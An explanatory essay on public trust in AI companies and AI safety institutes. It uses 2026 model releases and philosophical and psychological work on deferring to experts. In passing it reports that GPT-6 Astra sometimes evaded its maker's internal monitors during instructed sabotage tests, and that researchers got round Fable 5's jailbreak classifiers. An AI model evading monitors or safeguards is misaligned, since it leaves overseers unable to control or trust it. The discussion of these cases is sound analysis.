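# Public trust in AI companies and AI safety institutes

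## Who asks for the public's trust on AI risk

Public trust in AI companies and AI safety institutes is ordinary people's willingness to rely on what these organisations tell them about the dangers of advanced AI. It matters because hardly anyone can check these claims themselves. For example, a member of the public has to take someone else's word on whether a new model (the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot) could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and the people best placed to answer usually work for the company that sells the model.

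A case from 2026 shows the difficulty. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it said it had "made safe for general use". Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic was offering only to selected network defenders because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The main difference is that Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. To support its claim, Anthropic reported that outsiders in a "bug bounty" had spent over 1,000 hours looking for flaws without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also reported that the British government's institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

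A member of the public can do very little with this information. She could buy access and try a few dozen tricks, but she would learn almost nothing from failing about what a skilled attacker could manage in a month. She also can't judge how good the bounty hunters were. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify its users' nationality. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic said that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards, that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that a new classifier now blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It added that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". All of this may well be accurate, but readers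 of the post get the government testers' verdict from the company whose product was being tested.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked for similar trust in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI defined that level and decided that its own protections were good enough for release. One of its more reassuring figures is that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but readers can't rerun the simulation that produced it, which used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

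### Companies, institutes and outside evaluators

Three kinds of organisation ask the public to believe them about AI risk. Each acts as an expert body, meaning that it judges technical risk for people who cannot judge it themselves. They differ considerably in who funds them and how much information they can access.

AI companies build the models, test them and decide when to release them. They get their money from customers and investors, so delaying a launch is costly. The tension between safety and speed shows in Anthropic's statement that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". No one has better access to the models than the companies do. A company can examine its model at every stage of training and watch its own staff use it for weeks before anyone else knows that it exists. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety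 Institute* (2023) noted that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million of public money a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models both before and after release. Its founding plan made information sharing with companies voluntary. The plan also said that the institute is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and is not responsible for release decisions. A newspaper reader could easily miss these limits, which mean that the institute's testing of a model does not certify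 it as safe.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and Congress largely determines its funding each year. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, put the American budget at $10 million for 2024/25, against an initial £100 million for the British institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. That focus is far from harms such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager, so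 a US government test of a chatbot may not have examined them. The centre is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in the government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

These institutes see models before release mostly by agreement. A presidential order of June 2026 asked companies to give the US government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before launch (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026), gives officials no authority to approve or block a release. The White House finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI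 models remains hidden*). Ten days after signing the June order, the government did effectively take a model off the market, but it used export controls, a separate power, and acted after the launch.

The British institute's access to models depends on the US government as well as on the companies. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, but dropped the request in October 2026, according to a newspaper report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The European Union's AI Office is different because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. CFG found that it was the only body in the international group with regulatory powers, and argued that for this and other reasons it was not really a safety institute.

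Outside evaluators are non-governmental organisations that test or review an AI company's systems or safety claims. They include METR, a Californian non-profit that researches what AI systems can do, and commercial "red teams" that attack a client's model to find its weak points. Anthropic relied on several outside evaluators in making its case for Fable 5. One of them, which Anthropic did not name in its announcement, found that the model complied with none of the evaluator's harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the evaluator used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

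Commercial evaluators need paying clients, unlike non-profit ones, which can rely on donations and grants. The commercial arrangement is about to spread in the United States. Six companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each has since agreed to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies will presumably pay these auditors, since they are hiring them. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law specifies what a financial audit must cover and when it is due. The AI pledges remain voluntary and, as Stan pointed out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

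An evaluator without legal powers sees only what the company chooses to show it, for as long as the company allows. The length of access matters as much as the finding, because "no universal jailbreak" after two days is much weaker evidence than the same result after two months. Even the British institute had only what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window" with Fable 5 before launch. The most consequential outside finding about that model came from Amazon, a business partner that sells access to it through its cloud service, rather than from an evaluation body.

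### How the institutes got their names

The institutes are young and have changed their names often enough to confuse anyone who reads about them across several years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK government founds the AI Safety Institute, building on its Frontier AI Taskforce |
| February 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, acquires its first leadership |
| February 2025 | The British body becomes the AI Security Institute |
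| June 2025 | The American body becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Second half of 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |

NIST's acting director, Burkhardt (2025), presented the 2025 change as a reform made under President Trump's direction in *NIST Announcements*. The centre's name last changed between 30 June 2026, when Anthropic still wrote "CAISI", and 12 October, when the new name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The new name's last two letters stand for "super intelligence", but the centre has not limited itself to machines cleverer than people. The US government now uses the term for AI of every kind, as Terrill (2026) explained in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

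Both institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names, but that alone is poor evidence that their work has changed. The AI Security Institute still studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and whether people could keep control of them if they did not. Who directs the work is a separate question, currently at issue in Washington, where CAISSI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

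### Trust and its neighbours

Everyday speech uses "trust" for several different things. Buying a house supplies an example of each.

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone's word or action when you cannot check it and could be harmed if it fails. A house buyer who cannot see inside the walls trusts the surveyor when they accept his word that the damp is harmless. Reliance is only counting on something to work, whatever its motives or lack of them, as the surveyor counts on his damp meter. The buyer will feel betrayed if the surveyor lied, whereas the surveyor will just be annoyed if his meter breaks.

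Trustworthiness means deserving trust, through competence, honesty, and concern for the people who depend on you. A house surveyor is trustworthy if he understands damp, reports what he finds, and cares whether the buyer ends up with a rotten house. More trust is not always better, because buyers may trust an incompetent surveyor who is charming or distrust an expert who is gruff. Buyers should want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the surveyor's actual trustworthiness.

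Suppose the surveyor gets most of his work through an estate agent, who earns nothing unless the sale goes through. He then has a conflict of interest, which is a secondary interest, financial or not, that could bias a judgment he has a duty to make impartially. The term describes his situation and doesn't imply wrongdoing, so it applies even if his report is accurate. A social tie is a link between an overseer and those they oversee, through family, friendship, a shared household, former employment or membership of the same movement. The surveyor has a social tie if he once shared a flat with the seller, even if no money passes between them.

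Disclosure means telling those who rely on a judgment about the interests or ties of the person who made it, as when the surveyor mentions the old flatmate before handing over his report. The buyer then has to decide how far to discount the report, and she may have no idea. Recusal avoids this problem by having a colleague do the job instead, which works well in a town with plenty of surveyors. Advanced AI has fewer experts to choose from. The vice-chair of Britain's AI Security Institute used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and one of the institute's research directors came from Google DeepMind. These are social ties in the sense just given, and nobody can judge from them alone how well either person does the work.

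### The product and the institution behind it

A person can trust an AI product while distrusting the company that makes it, or trust the company but not the product. Someone may let a chatbot plan their holidays and still disbelieve everything its maker publishes about catastrophic risk. Someone else may think the company is candid about the risks and, for that reason, refuse to give its software access to their bank account.

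In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in tests where staff instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. A reader who believes this has a reason to be warier of the product and some reason to think better of the company's honesty. A poll that asks only "Do you trust AI?" cannot record both reactions. Many polls ask roughly that question, or ask about "AI companies" without specifying whether respondents should rate the usefulness of an app, the handling of their data or the truth of a safety claim.

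The gap is wider for government institutes, because most people never use anything an institute makes. Trusting CAISSI's measurement of a model's hacking ability is no reason to trust that model's medical advice. Rising use of chatbots shows that people rely on them, often for small matters, but not that they accept what companies or governments say about risk.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

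Philosophers can set out the conditions under which a layperson ought to believe an expert body, but deciding whether CAISSI or Anthropic meets them requires facts. A survey records what a sample of people said at a particular time. If researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups, they can also learn whether a text changed the answers, but not whether the people who changed their minds were right to do so. Psychological experiments establish causes in the same way, but often the organisations are invented and the participants have little at stake.

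The histories of earlier technologies involve real stakes and consequences that took years to unfold, but so much happened at once that it is hard to say which event damaged public trust. Experiments on disclosure can isolate the effect of an adviser admitting to a conflict of interest, but most of them concern settings such as medicine and finance, so applying them to AI oversight means arguing by analogy. Only the record of the AI companies and institutes bears directly on whether these organisations deserve to be believed, and the organisations themselves wrote a good part of that record, including most of what is known about the Fable 5 episode.

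## When it is reasonable to trust an expert body

People who accept an institute's or a company's word about a model's dangers believe something without having the evidence for it. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is often reasonable, although an old ideal of rationality, which Kant put as the maxim "think for oneself", treats it as a failing. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, yet he had no evidence of his own for either. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them, and he doubted that he had the mathematical ability to follow the case for relativity at all.

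A hospital manager might believe a testing body's statement that a certain model cannot break into her network. She hasn't run the tests and lacks the skill to do so, and she can't judge the results and may not even understand them. On Hardwig's account, she can still believe the statement rationally if she has good reason to think that the testers did the work needed to find out. He argued that if we denied this, we would have to say that most beliefs in a complex society are irrational and that people become less rational as their society learns more. Scientists are in the same position much of the time. Hardwig cited a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

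He also held that someone like the manager has evidence about the testers but not about the model. Almassi (2007) disputed this claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. If an expert's word isn't evidence, then physicists who rely on their colleagues' figures lack evidence for much of physics, which is hard to accept. Whether the testers' word counts as evidence matters little here, since on either view the manager depends on someone having actually examined the model.

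Hardwig argued that laypeople may put objections to an expert but must let the expert decide whether the objections are any good. He allowed exceptions for an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument and find the fault. That safeguard is weak for an unreleased AI model, because the developer's peers at universities and rival firms can't examine the model. So a layperson has fair grounds for not deferring to a company about its own product. But this leaves her not knowing whether the model is safe, and gives her no reason to think it is dangerous.

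Hardwig granted that when experts disagree, a layperson has no method for choosing between them unless she can somehow rank them. She should suspend belief or, if she can't, admit that she is choosing on a non-rational basis.

### Goldman's five checks

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and the experts' track records.

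In a hypothetical dispute, a company's chief scientist says that its new model cannot give an amateur useful help in attacking a city's water supply, and a university researcher says that it can. A city councillor with no technical training has to decide whom to believe.

The councillor could start by listening to the scientist and the researcher argue. Most of their premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true. She also can't judge how well they support the conclusion, but she can see whether each side answers the other. If the researcher rebuts every point and the scientist rebuts none, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the researcher knows more. He gives much less weight to quick and smooth delivery, which coaching can produce. In this dispute, however, the scientist may refuse to describe the attacks his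 team tried because the description would help attackers, and the researcher can't rebut test results that he hasn't seen. The councillor can then learn very little from an unanswered point.

Counting heads has a more exact flaw. Suppose that 30 other experts side with the company. Goldman asks what a second expert's agreement adds to the first's, and answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The force of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. When experts X and Y both believe a claim H, the ratio is the product of two fractions (the upright bar means "given"):

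[P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)]

The left-hand fraction measures the weight of X's opinion alone. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether H is true or false, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This holds whether Y copies X every time or only 40% of the time.

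The councillor therefore needs to know how the 30 reached their view. If they ran their own tests or checked the company's reasoning for errors, their agreement is good evidence. If they all read the company's report and believed it, she still has only one opinion. The same applies to 30 academics who signed the researcher's open letter because they trust him. Goldman adds that people in one field commonly share influences even when they don't copy each other, and that agreement among a smaller but more independent group can be stronger evidence than agreement among a larger one. AI specialists who trained in the same few laboratories, use the same tests and take grants from the same donors would be a severe case of shared influence.

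Comparing credentials has a similar problem. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that a candidate has mastered what they regard as the field's methods and facts. If they share a mistake, they will probably certify people who share it too. Credentials also help most when they match the question, as a medical licence does for a diagnosis, but there is no equivalent licence for judging whether an AI model is dangerous. The company's scientist may be brilliant at building models but know almost nothing about how water plants fail.

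Outsiders can find out about experts' interests more easily. Goldman says that a novice with nothing else to go on is justified in preferring an expert who shows no sign of bias to one who is clearly biased. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that about 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The funding may have influenced the researchers' judgment, or companies may have chosen to sponsor work on drugs that already looked promising. Someone reading a favourable company-funded report can't tell which explanation applies, and so has reason to give it less weight.

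In the water dispute, the scientist's employer stands to lose sales if the model looks dangerous. The researcher may also have a stake, since people who live on grants for studying AI's dangers have an interest in finding some. Goldman warns that a whole research community can exaggerate its evidence to improve its funding prospects. If the two interests are of similar size, they don't help the councillor decide which expert to trust. A bias shared by everyone in the field is worse, because it also makes the number of experts who agree and their credentials less reliable guides, and leaves no unbiased expert to compare them with.

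Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Laypeople in 2001 couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge. Parts of the AI dispute can be checked in the same way. If the scientist said of four earlier models that outsiders would not get round their safeguards, and outsiders did so within a week each time, the councillor can tell without any training that the scientist has a poor record on this question.

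Track records are less helpful for judging forecasts of disasters that have never happened. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 10%, and ten years pass without one. The calmer expert's figure gave that outcome a probability of about 0.90 and the more worried expert's about 0.35, so the evidence favours the calmer expert by only 2.6 to 1. Someone who initially found them equally credible should still give the worried expert more than a one in four chance of being right. A sound warning can also look mistaken, because if people act on it the disaster may never come. And an evaluator with an excellent history of finding software flaws might not be good at judging whether a model would deceive its makers.

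Goldman described his own conclusion as "decidedly mixed". For AI, a lot depends on how large the question is. Experts' interests and track records can help a novice somewhat in judging whether a safeguard will last a month. But if the question is whether some future model could escape human control, she can't assess the arguments or interpret how many experts are on each side. To that extent, Hardwig's advice to suspend belief seems right, though suspending belief doesn't mean assuming that all is well.

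### What a conflicted evaluator's report is worth

A conflict of interest rarely makes a report worthless. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a reader should discount the report, regardless of how people actually respond to conflicts. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident that a model is safe. One evaluator is independent, and another has a conflict of interest that makes it reluctant to report danger.

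| | Independent evaluator | Conflicted evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reporting "safe" if the model is safe | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Chance of reporting "safe" if the model is dangerous | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Reader's belief in safety after a "safe" report | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Reader's belief in danger after an "unsafe" report | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The last two rows follow from counting the results for a hypothetical 1,000 such models, 800 safe and 200 dangerous. The independent evaluator passes 760 of the safe models and 20 of the dangerous ones, so about 97% of its passes are safe. The conflicted evaluator passes 784 and 100, so 89% of its passes are safe, which is not much better than the 80% the reader started with. The independent evaluator raises the alarm over 40 safe models and 180 dangerous ones, so 82% of its alarms are right. The conflicted evaluator raises it over 16 safe models and 100 dangerous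 ones, so 86% of its alarms are right.

An unfavourable finding from the conflicted evaluator therefore carries more weight than the same finding from the independent one, much as a confession carries more weight than an accusation. However, this depends on how rarely the conflicted evaluator condemns safe models. If it wrongly condemned 5% of them, as the independent one does, the reader's estimated probability that the model is dangerous would be only 0.71 after an "unsafe" report. It also depends on which finding benefits the source. A company may gain from a frightening result that makes its model look powerful, and a campaigner may use one to raise money. In those cases, the reassuring finding goes against the source's interest.

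Collecting more reports does not easily make up for a conflict of interest either. With these numbers, a reader would need four "safe" reports from conflicted evaluators to be more reassured than by one from the independent evaluator, assuming the four make their mistakes separately. If they share a funder and would all overlook the same problem, the last three reports give no further evidence of safety.

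A company can also make independent evaluations less trustworthy by choosing which ones to publish. If it can hire five independent evaluators and release only a favourable report, a dangerous model has about a 41% chance of receiving at least one, again assuming the evaluators' errors are independent. A reader who sees a favourable report and knows about this arrangement should be about 91% confident that the model is safe, instead of 97%.

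### O'Neill on trust and transparency

The philosopher O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that the aim should be to place trust in the trustworthy and refuse it to the untrustworthy, whereas organisations that worry about public trust usually just want more of it. Investors lost money by trusting Bernard Madoff, who defrauded them, and parents who distrusted the MMR vaccine and refused it left their children at greater risk of measles. Surveys of who trusts whom can't settle who deserves trust, since respondents may have misplaced theirs. O'Neill gives a reason why finding out who deserves trust is much harder. Untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because their false claims would fail if others could easily detect them.

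She advises asking narrower questions. People seldom need to know whether bankers in general are trustworthy, but they may need to know whether to believe a particular claim or rely on a particular promise, and they can look for relevant evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motive. Applied to AI, this means asking whether to believe OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra drew half as many misbehaviour flags as its predecessor, rather than whether OpenAI is a trustworthy company.

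In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill argued that openness, the usual remedy for doubt about such statements, certainly destroys secrecy but may do little to limit deception, and can even add to the ways of deceiving people. Her lecture on audit adds that institutions often publish material outsiders can't use. Simplified versions, such as league tables that rank schools by exam passes, are readable but rest on doubtful assumptions, for instance that a grade means the same thing in every subject. A green "safe" label on a chatbot would have the same fault. O'Neill also points out that polls generally showed trust falling over the 20 or 30 years in which institutions became more accountable. The timing alone does not prove that accountability caused the decline, and she accepts that malpractice explains some of it.

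I find her case against transparency strongest where laypeople have to do the reading themselves.

Published details can also help laypeople indirectly. A journalist or rival scientist who understands a technical report may find an error in it and say so, and a company that expects this has a reason to be careful. Someone competent has then checked the report, although laypeople still have to decide whether to believe the critic or the company.

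### Whether the public can calibrate its trust

Research on public attitudes to AI has often pursued the aim that O'Neill rejects. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, the governance scholars Busuioc and Maggetti criticise it for offering many recipes for raising people's trust, with little regard to whether the systems deserve it. They call the likely result "manufactured trust", which *Worthy of Trust?* (Maggetti and Busuioc, 2025) defines as inflated trust that does not reflect a system's underlying quality. They defend some "healthy skepticism" as necessary for holding those who build and use AI to account. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) summarises their 2026 journal article as favouring calibrated trust grounded in vulnerability, accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. Busuioc and Maggetti are writing about AI systems, particularly those that governments use,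 but their argument also applies to the bodies that vouch for them. For example, a publicity campaign that raised confidence in a safety institute without improving its tests would be manufacturing trust.

One objection is that the public lacks the signals it needs to calibrate its trust. A company's internal safety procedures cannot serve as a reliable signal to outsiders, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). The signals that do reach people may mislead them. *Earned, Not Manufactured* points to human-like cues and design choices that can make users trust a chatbot whether or not it meets any standard. A reader who can't tell which of the two invented evaluators wrote a "safe" report, and thinks each equally likely, should be about 93% confident in the report either way. She then trusts the conflicted evaluator too much and the independent one too little, even though her reasoning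 is sound.

One reply is to give the public fewer and better signals. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes independent certification. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) goes further, arguing that ordinary people can relate to AI only as an institution, and that public trust will come only from a regulatory system that offers some guarantee of protection. Hardwig would say that this extends people's dependence on experts to the certifier or the regulator. It could still make their task easier, because a body that assesses many models builds up a record, and one record is easier to follow than dozens of separate company claims. For this to work, the body has to make claims that events can prove wrong, and somebody has to track how often they do.

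*Trust AI regulation?* (2025) offers some theoretical support for the idea, using evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how successful strategies spread through a population. In the model, effective regulation and trustworthy AI emerge when users can base their trust on how effective the regulators are, provided that regulation doesn't cost too much. Real users would first have to find out how effective their regulators are, and a failing regulator has the same reason to hide its failure as any other untrustworthy body.

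## How trust in risk managers forms and breaks

Most people never find out how effective a regulator is, but they still form an opinion of it. Psychologists have studied such opinions for decades, usually by asking people about those who manage nuclear plants, food additives or mobile-phone masts. These studies describe how people actually judge an expert body, which can be very different from how a novice using Goldman's five checks would judge it.

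### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of the research uses some version of a short list from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They reviewed 23 earlier accounts of why people trust one another, some of which named as many as ten qualities, and argued that ability, benevolence and integrity cover most of what those accounts described.

Ability is skill in the matter at hand, so an engineer may deserve trust with a calculation but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, so a firm that pursues profit at all costs and never pretends otherwise still lacks integrity to anyone who objects to that principle. Such a firm is predictable, but Mayer and colleagues hold that predictability isn't enough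 for trust. Staff whose manager always "shoots the messenger" can predict his reaction, and so they keep bad news from him.

They also argue that serious doubt about any one of the qualities can undermine trust. Suppose a junior employee is thinking of confessing a mistake to a senior colleague. If the colleague is skilled and honest but has no attachment to her, he may use what he learns to help the company in a way that hurts her. A kind colleague who doesn't understand the company may harm her career just as much.

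People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which matters most when they know nothing about the other party. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter more than benevolence early in a relationship, because third parties can report on someone's honesty, but people need direct dealings with him to learn whether he cares about them. Hardly anyone has direct dealings with an AI safety institute. If the argument carries over from individuals to institutions, most of the public will stay at this early stage and judge the institute by what others say about its honesty.

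That is a big assumption, because the 1995 paper is a theory without data and concerns one person trusting another at work. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) later tested part of the theory in a 14-month study of employees' trust in their top managers. Trust rose after the organisation introduced an appraisal system that staff found more acceptable, and perceptions of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity helped explain the link. These employees had something real at stake, which is unusual in this literature, but they knew far more about their managers than most citizens know about a regulator.

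*The determinants of trust and credibility in environmental risk communication* (Peters, Covello and McCallum, 1997) used American survey data and found that trust depended on perceptions of knowledge and expertise, openness and honesty, and concern and care. It also found that defying a negative stereotype is key to gaining trust. A company that people consider clever but uncaring should therefore gain more trust by visibly showing concern than by proving its cleverness again.

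A survey of this kind can't establish that showing concern would build trust. People who see an organisation as caring also tend to trust it, but Eiser and White (2006) point out in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* that the trust may cause the perception. Someone who already trusts a water company for some other reason may well tell an interviewer that it is competent and honest.

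### Why bad news weighs more

The best-known claim in the field is the asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Slovic (1993) wrote in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust usually forms slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake".

The claim rests on a study in which Slovic and his colleagues gave students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant, some good and some bad, and asked how far each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. The students had to treat each item as though it were the only one, according to Slovic's (1998) description of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*. Slovic originally published only the proportion of students who gave the most extreme answers. Eiser and White later reported averages for all 103 students on a scale that ran to 7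 in each direction. On average, bad items lowered trust by 4.73 points and good items raised it by 3.07.

Falsified records and employees drunk on the job damaged trust the most. Among the positive events, a local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust the most. A year without problems ranked near the bottom, not far above a donation to local charities.

Slovic explained the difference partly by how visible the events are. An accident or a lie is a definite incident, but it is hard to say how many good events make up a day of safe operation. He also thought people pay more attention to bad news and find it more credible. He saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, not the result of public ignorance or irrationality, and thought they were made worse by social and technological changes that destroy trust.

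Some of the asymmetry between losing and gaining trust may be sound reasoning. Suppose a well-run plant has a 99% chance of getting through a year without an accident, and a badly run plant has a 90% chance. A quiet year is then only 1.1 times as likely at the well-run plant, whereas an accident is 10 times as likely at the badly run one. By Bayes' rule, someone unsure how well a plant is run would be right to lose much more trust after an accident than they gain after a quiet year.

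The study is limited as a guide to real events because the students were predicting their reactions to a hypothetical plant, so it didn't measure any actual change in trust. The averages also depend on which items the researchers wrote. Falsifying records is extreme, while keeping good ones is part of the job, so some of the gap may come from comparing very bad news with mildly good news. However, Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found results consistent with the asymmetry among 393 student nurses, who were asked about risks in their own occupation.

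### Who hears the news, and what kind of news it is

Eiser and White think that bad news tends to affect trust more than good news does, but that other processes often limit the damage. They note that trust in public institutions fell steeply between the 1950s and the 1970s and then more or less levelled out. If every mistake did lasting damage and good conduct hardly helped, that trust ought to have disappeared by now.

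One possible explanation for the greater effect of bad news is that people interpret news to fit what they already believe. Slovic's students were judging an industry that many people disliked, so the bad news also confirmed their views. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, tried to separate this explanation from the possibility that bad news itself carries more weight, by asking 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall. But people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events to fit those views, which could explain much of the overall difference, since more Britons opposed the technology than supported it. Bad news also had more effect than good news on people with no firm view to confirm, so it may carry extra weight with them. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues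 (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, likewise found in two surveys that both the type of news and people's initial trust made a difference.

Eiser also had some evidence from a real disaster. He and two colleagues surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones. The survey measured views of nuclear power rather than trust in its managers, so it is only indirect evidence about the asymmetry principle.

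The kind of news also affects how much trust changes. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, sorted Slovic's items into policies, such as careful staff training, and single events, such as an accident. They then wrote new items for a smaller study. The table gives the average change in trust for the nuclear items, ignoring its direction.

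| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items, policies (maximum 7) | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| Slovic's items, events (maximum 7) | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| New items, policies (maximum 3) | 1.69 | 1.68 |
| New items, events (maximum 3) | 0.83 | 1.55 |

With Slovic's items, the gap between the effects of bad and good news on trust was more than three times as large for events as for policies. The gap for policies disappeared with the new items. White and Eiser reasoned that a policy covers many occasions, so it reveals more about the managers than one good deed does. When they attributed the news to the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed less negatively, good policies had more effect than bad ones.

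The participants took each policy as a fact, but someone who reads a real AI company's safety policy still has to ask whether the company follows it. Announcing a policy may therefore not earn a company as much trust as the study suggests.

Eiser and White also studied how people react to two kinds of mistake, false alarms and missed dangers. They wrote eight stories about a nuclear plant, in which a manager either raised the alarm or stayed calm, was right or wrong, and was open about what happened or hid it. They then asked 64 people how each story would change their trust.

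Trust rose by 0.22 points on average when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. Raising the alarm also helped, but whether managers were right about the danger made no statistically significant difference. Managers who shut the plant and warned residents because of what turned out to be a faulty sensor system gained more trust than managers who openly reported a real danger. Trust fell most when managers missed a danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted having ignored corrosion that led to a toxic leak.

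This is encouraging for an institute that worries about raising a false alarm over a new AI model, and rather discouraging for anyone who hopes the public will reward accuracy. I wouldn't draw a strong conclusion either way. Eiser and White called the work preliminary, and they tested reactions to one false alarm at a time, so their results don't show how many an institute could issue before losing trust. The false alarms also had no consequences for the participants, while a mistaken warning about an AI model might take away a product that people use every day.

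In a follow-up experiment, a doctor's mistake lowered people's trust in doctors generally, though by less than it lowered their trust in that doctor. If the same is true of AI evaluators, one evaluator's careless errors will also reduce trust in careful evaluators.

### Shared values and past performance

In all these experiments, participants learned something about how the managers had performed, but a new body has no track record. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003) applies a model to the risks of electromagnetic fields that offers a way to think about a new body's position.

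They separate two reasons for cooperating with an organisation. Trust, which they use in a narrower sense than usual, rests on the belief that the organisation shares your values, while confidence rests on its past performance. A resident might accept a phone mast near her house because the radiation agency seems to care about the same things she does, or because its measurements have always proved right. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2023), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, describe the distinction as one between an adviser's motives and competence. This is close to Mayer and colleagues' list, in which benevolence and integrity correspond to motives and ability to competence.

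The model implies that when a body has no track record to give people confidence, their cooperation has to come almost entirely from a sense of shared values. People would judge a new AI safety institute by whatever indicates whose side it is on, such as the government that founded it, the people who run it and the language it uses. Two voters with opposed politics could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the institute before it had tested any AI models. This is an inference from the model, and the electromagnetic-field study did not test it on new institutions.

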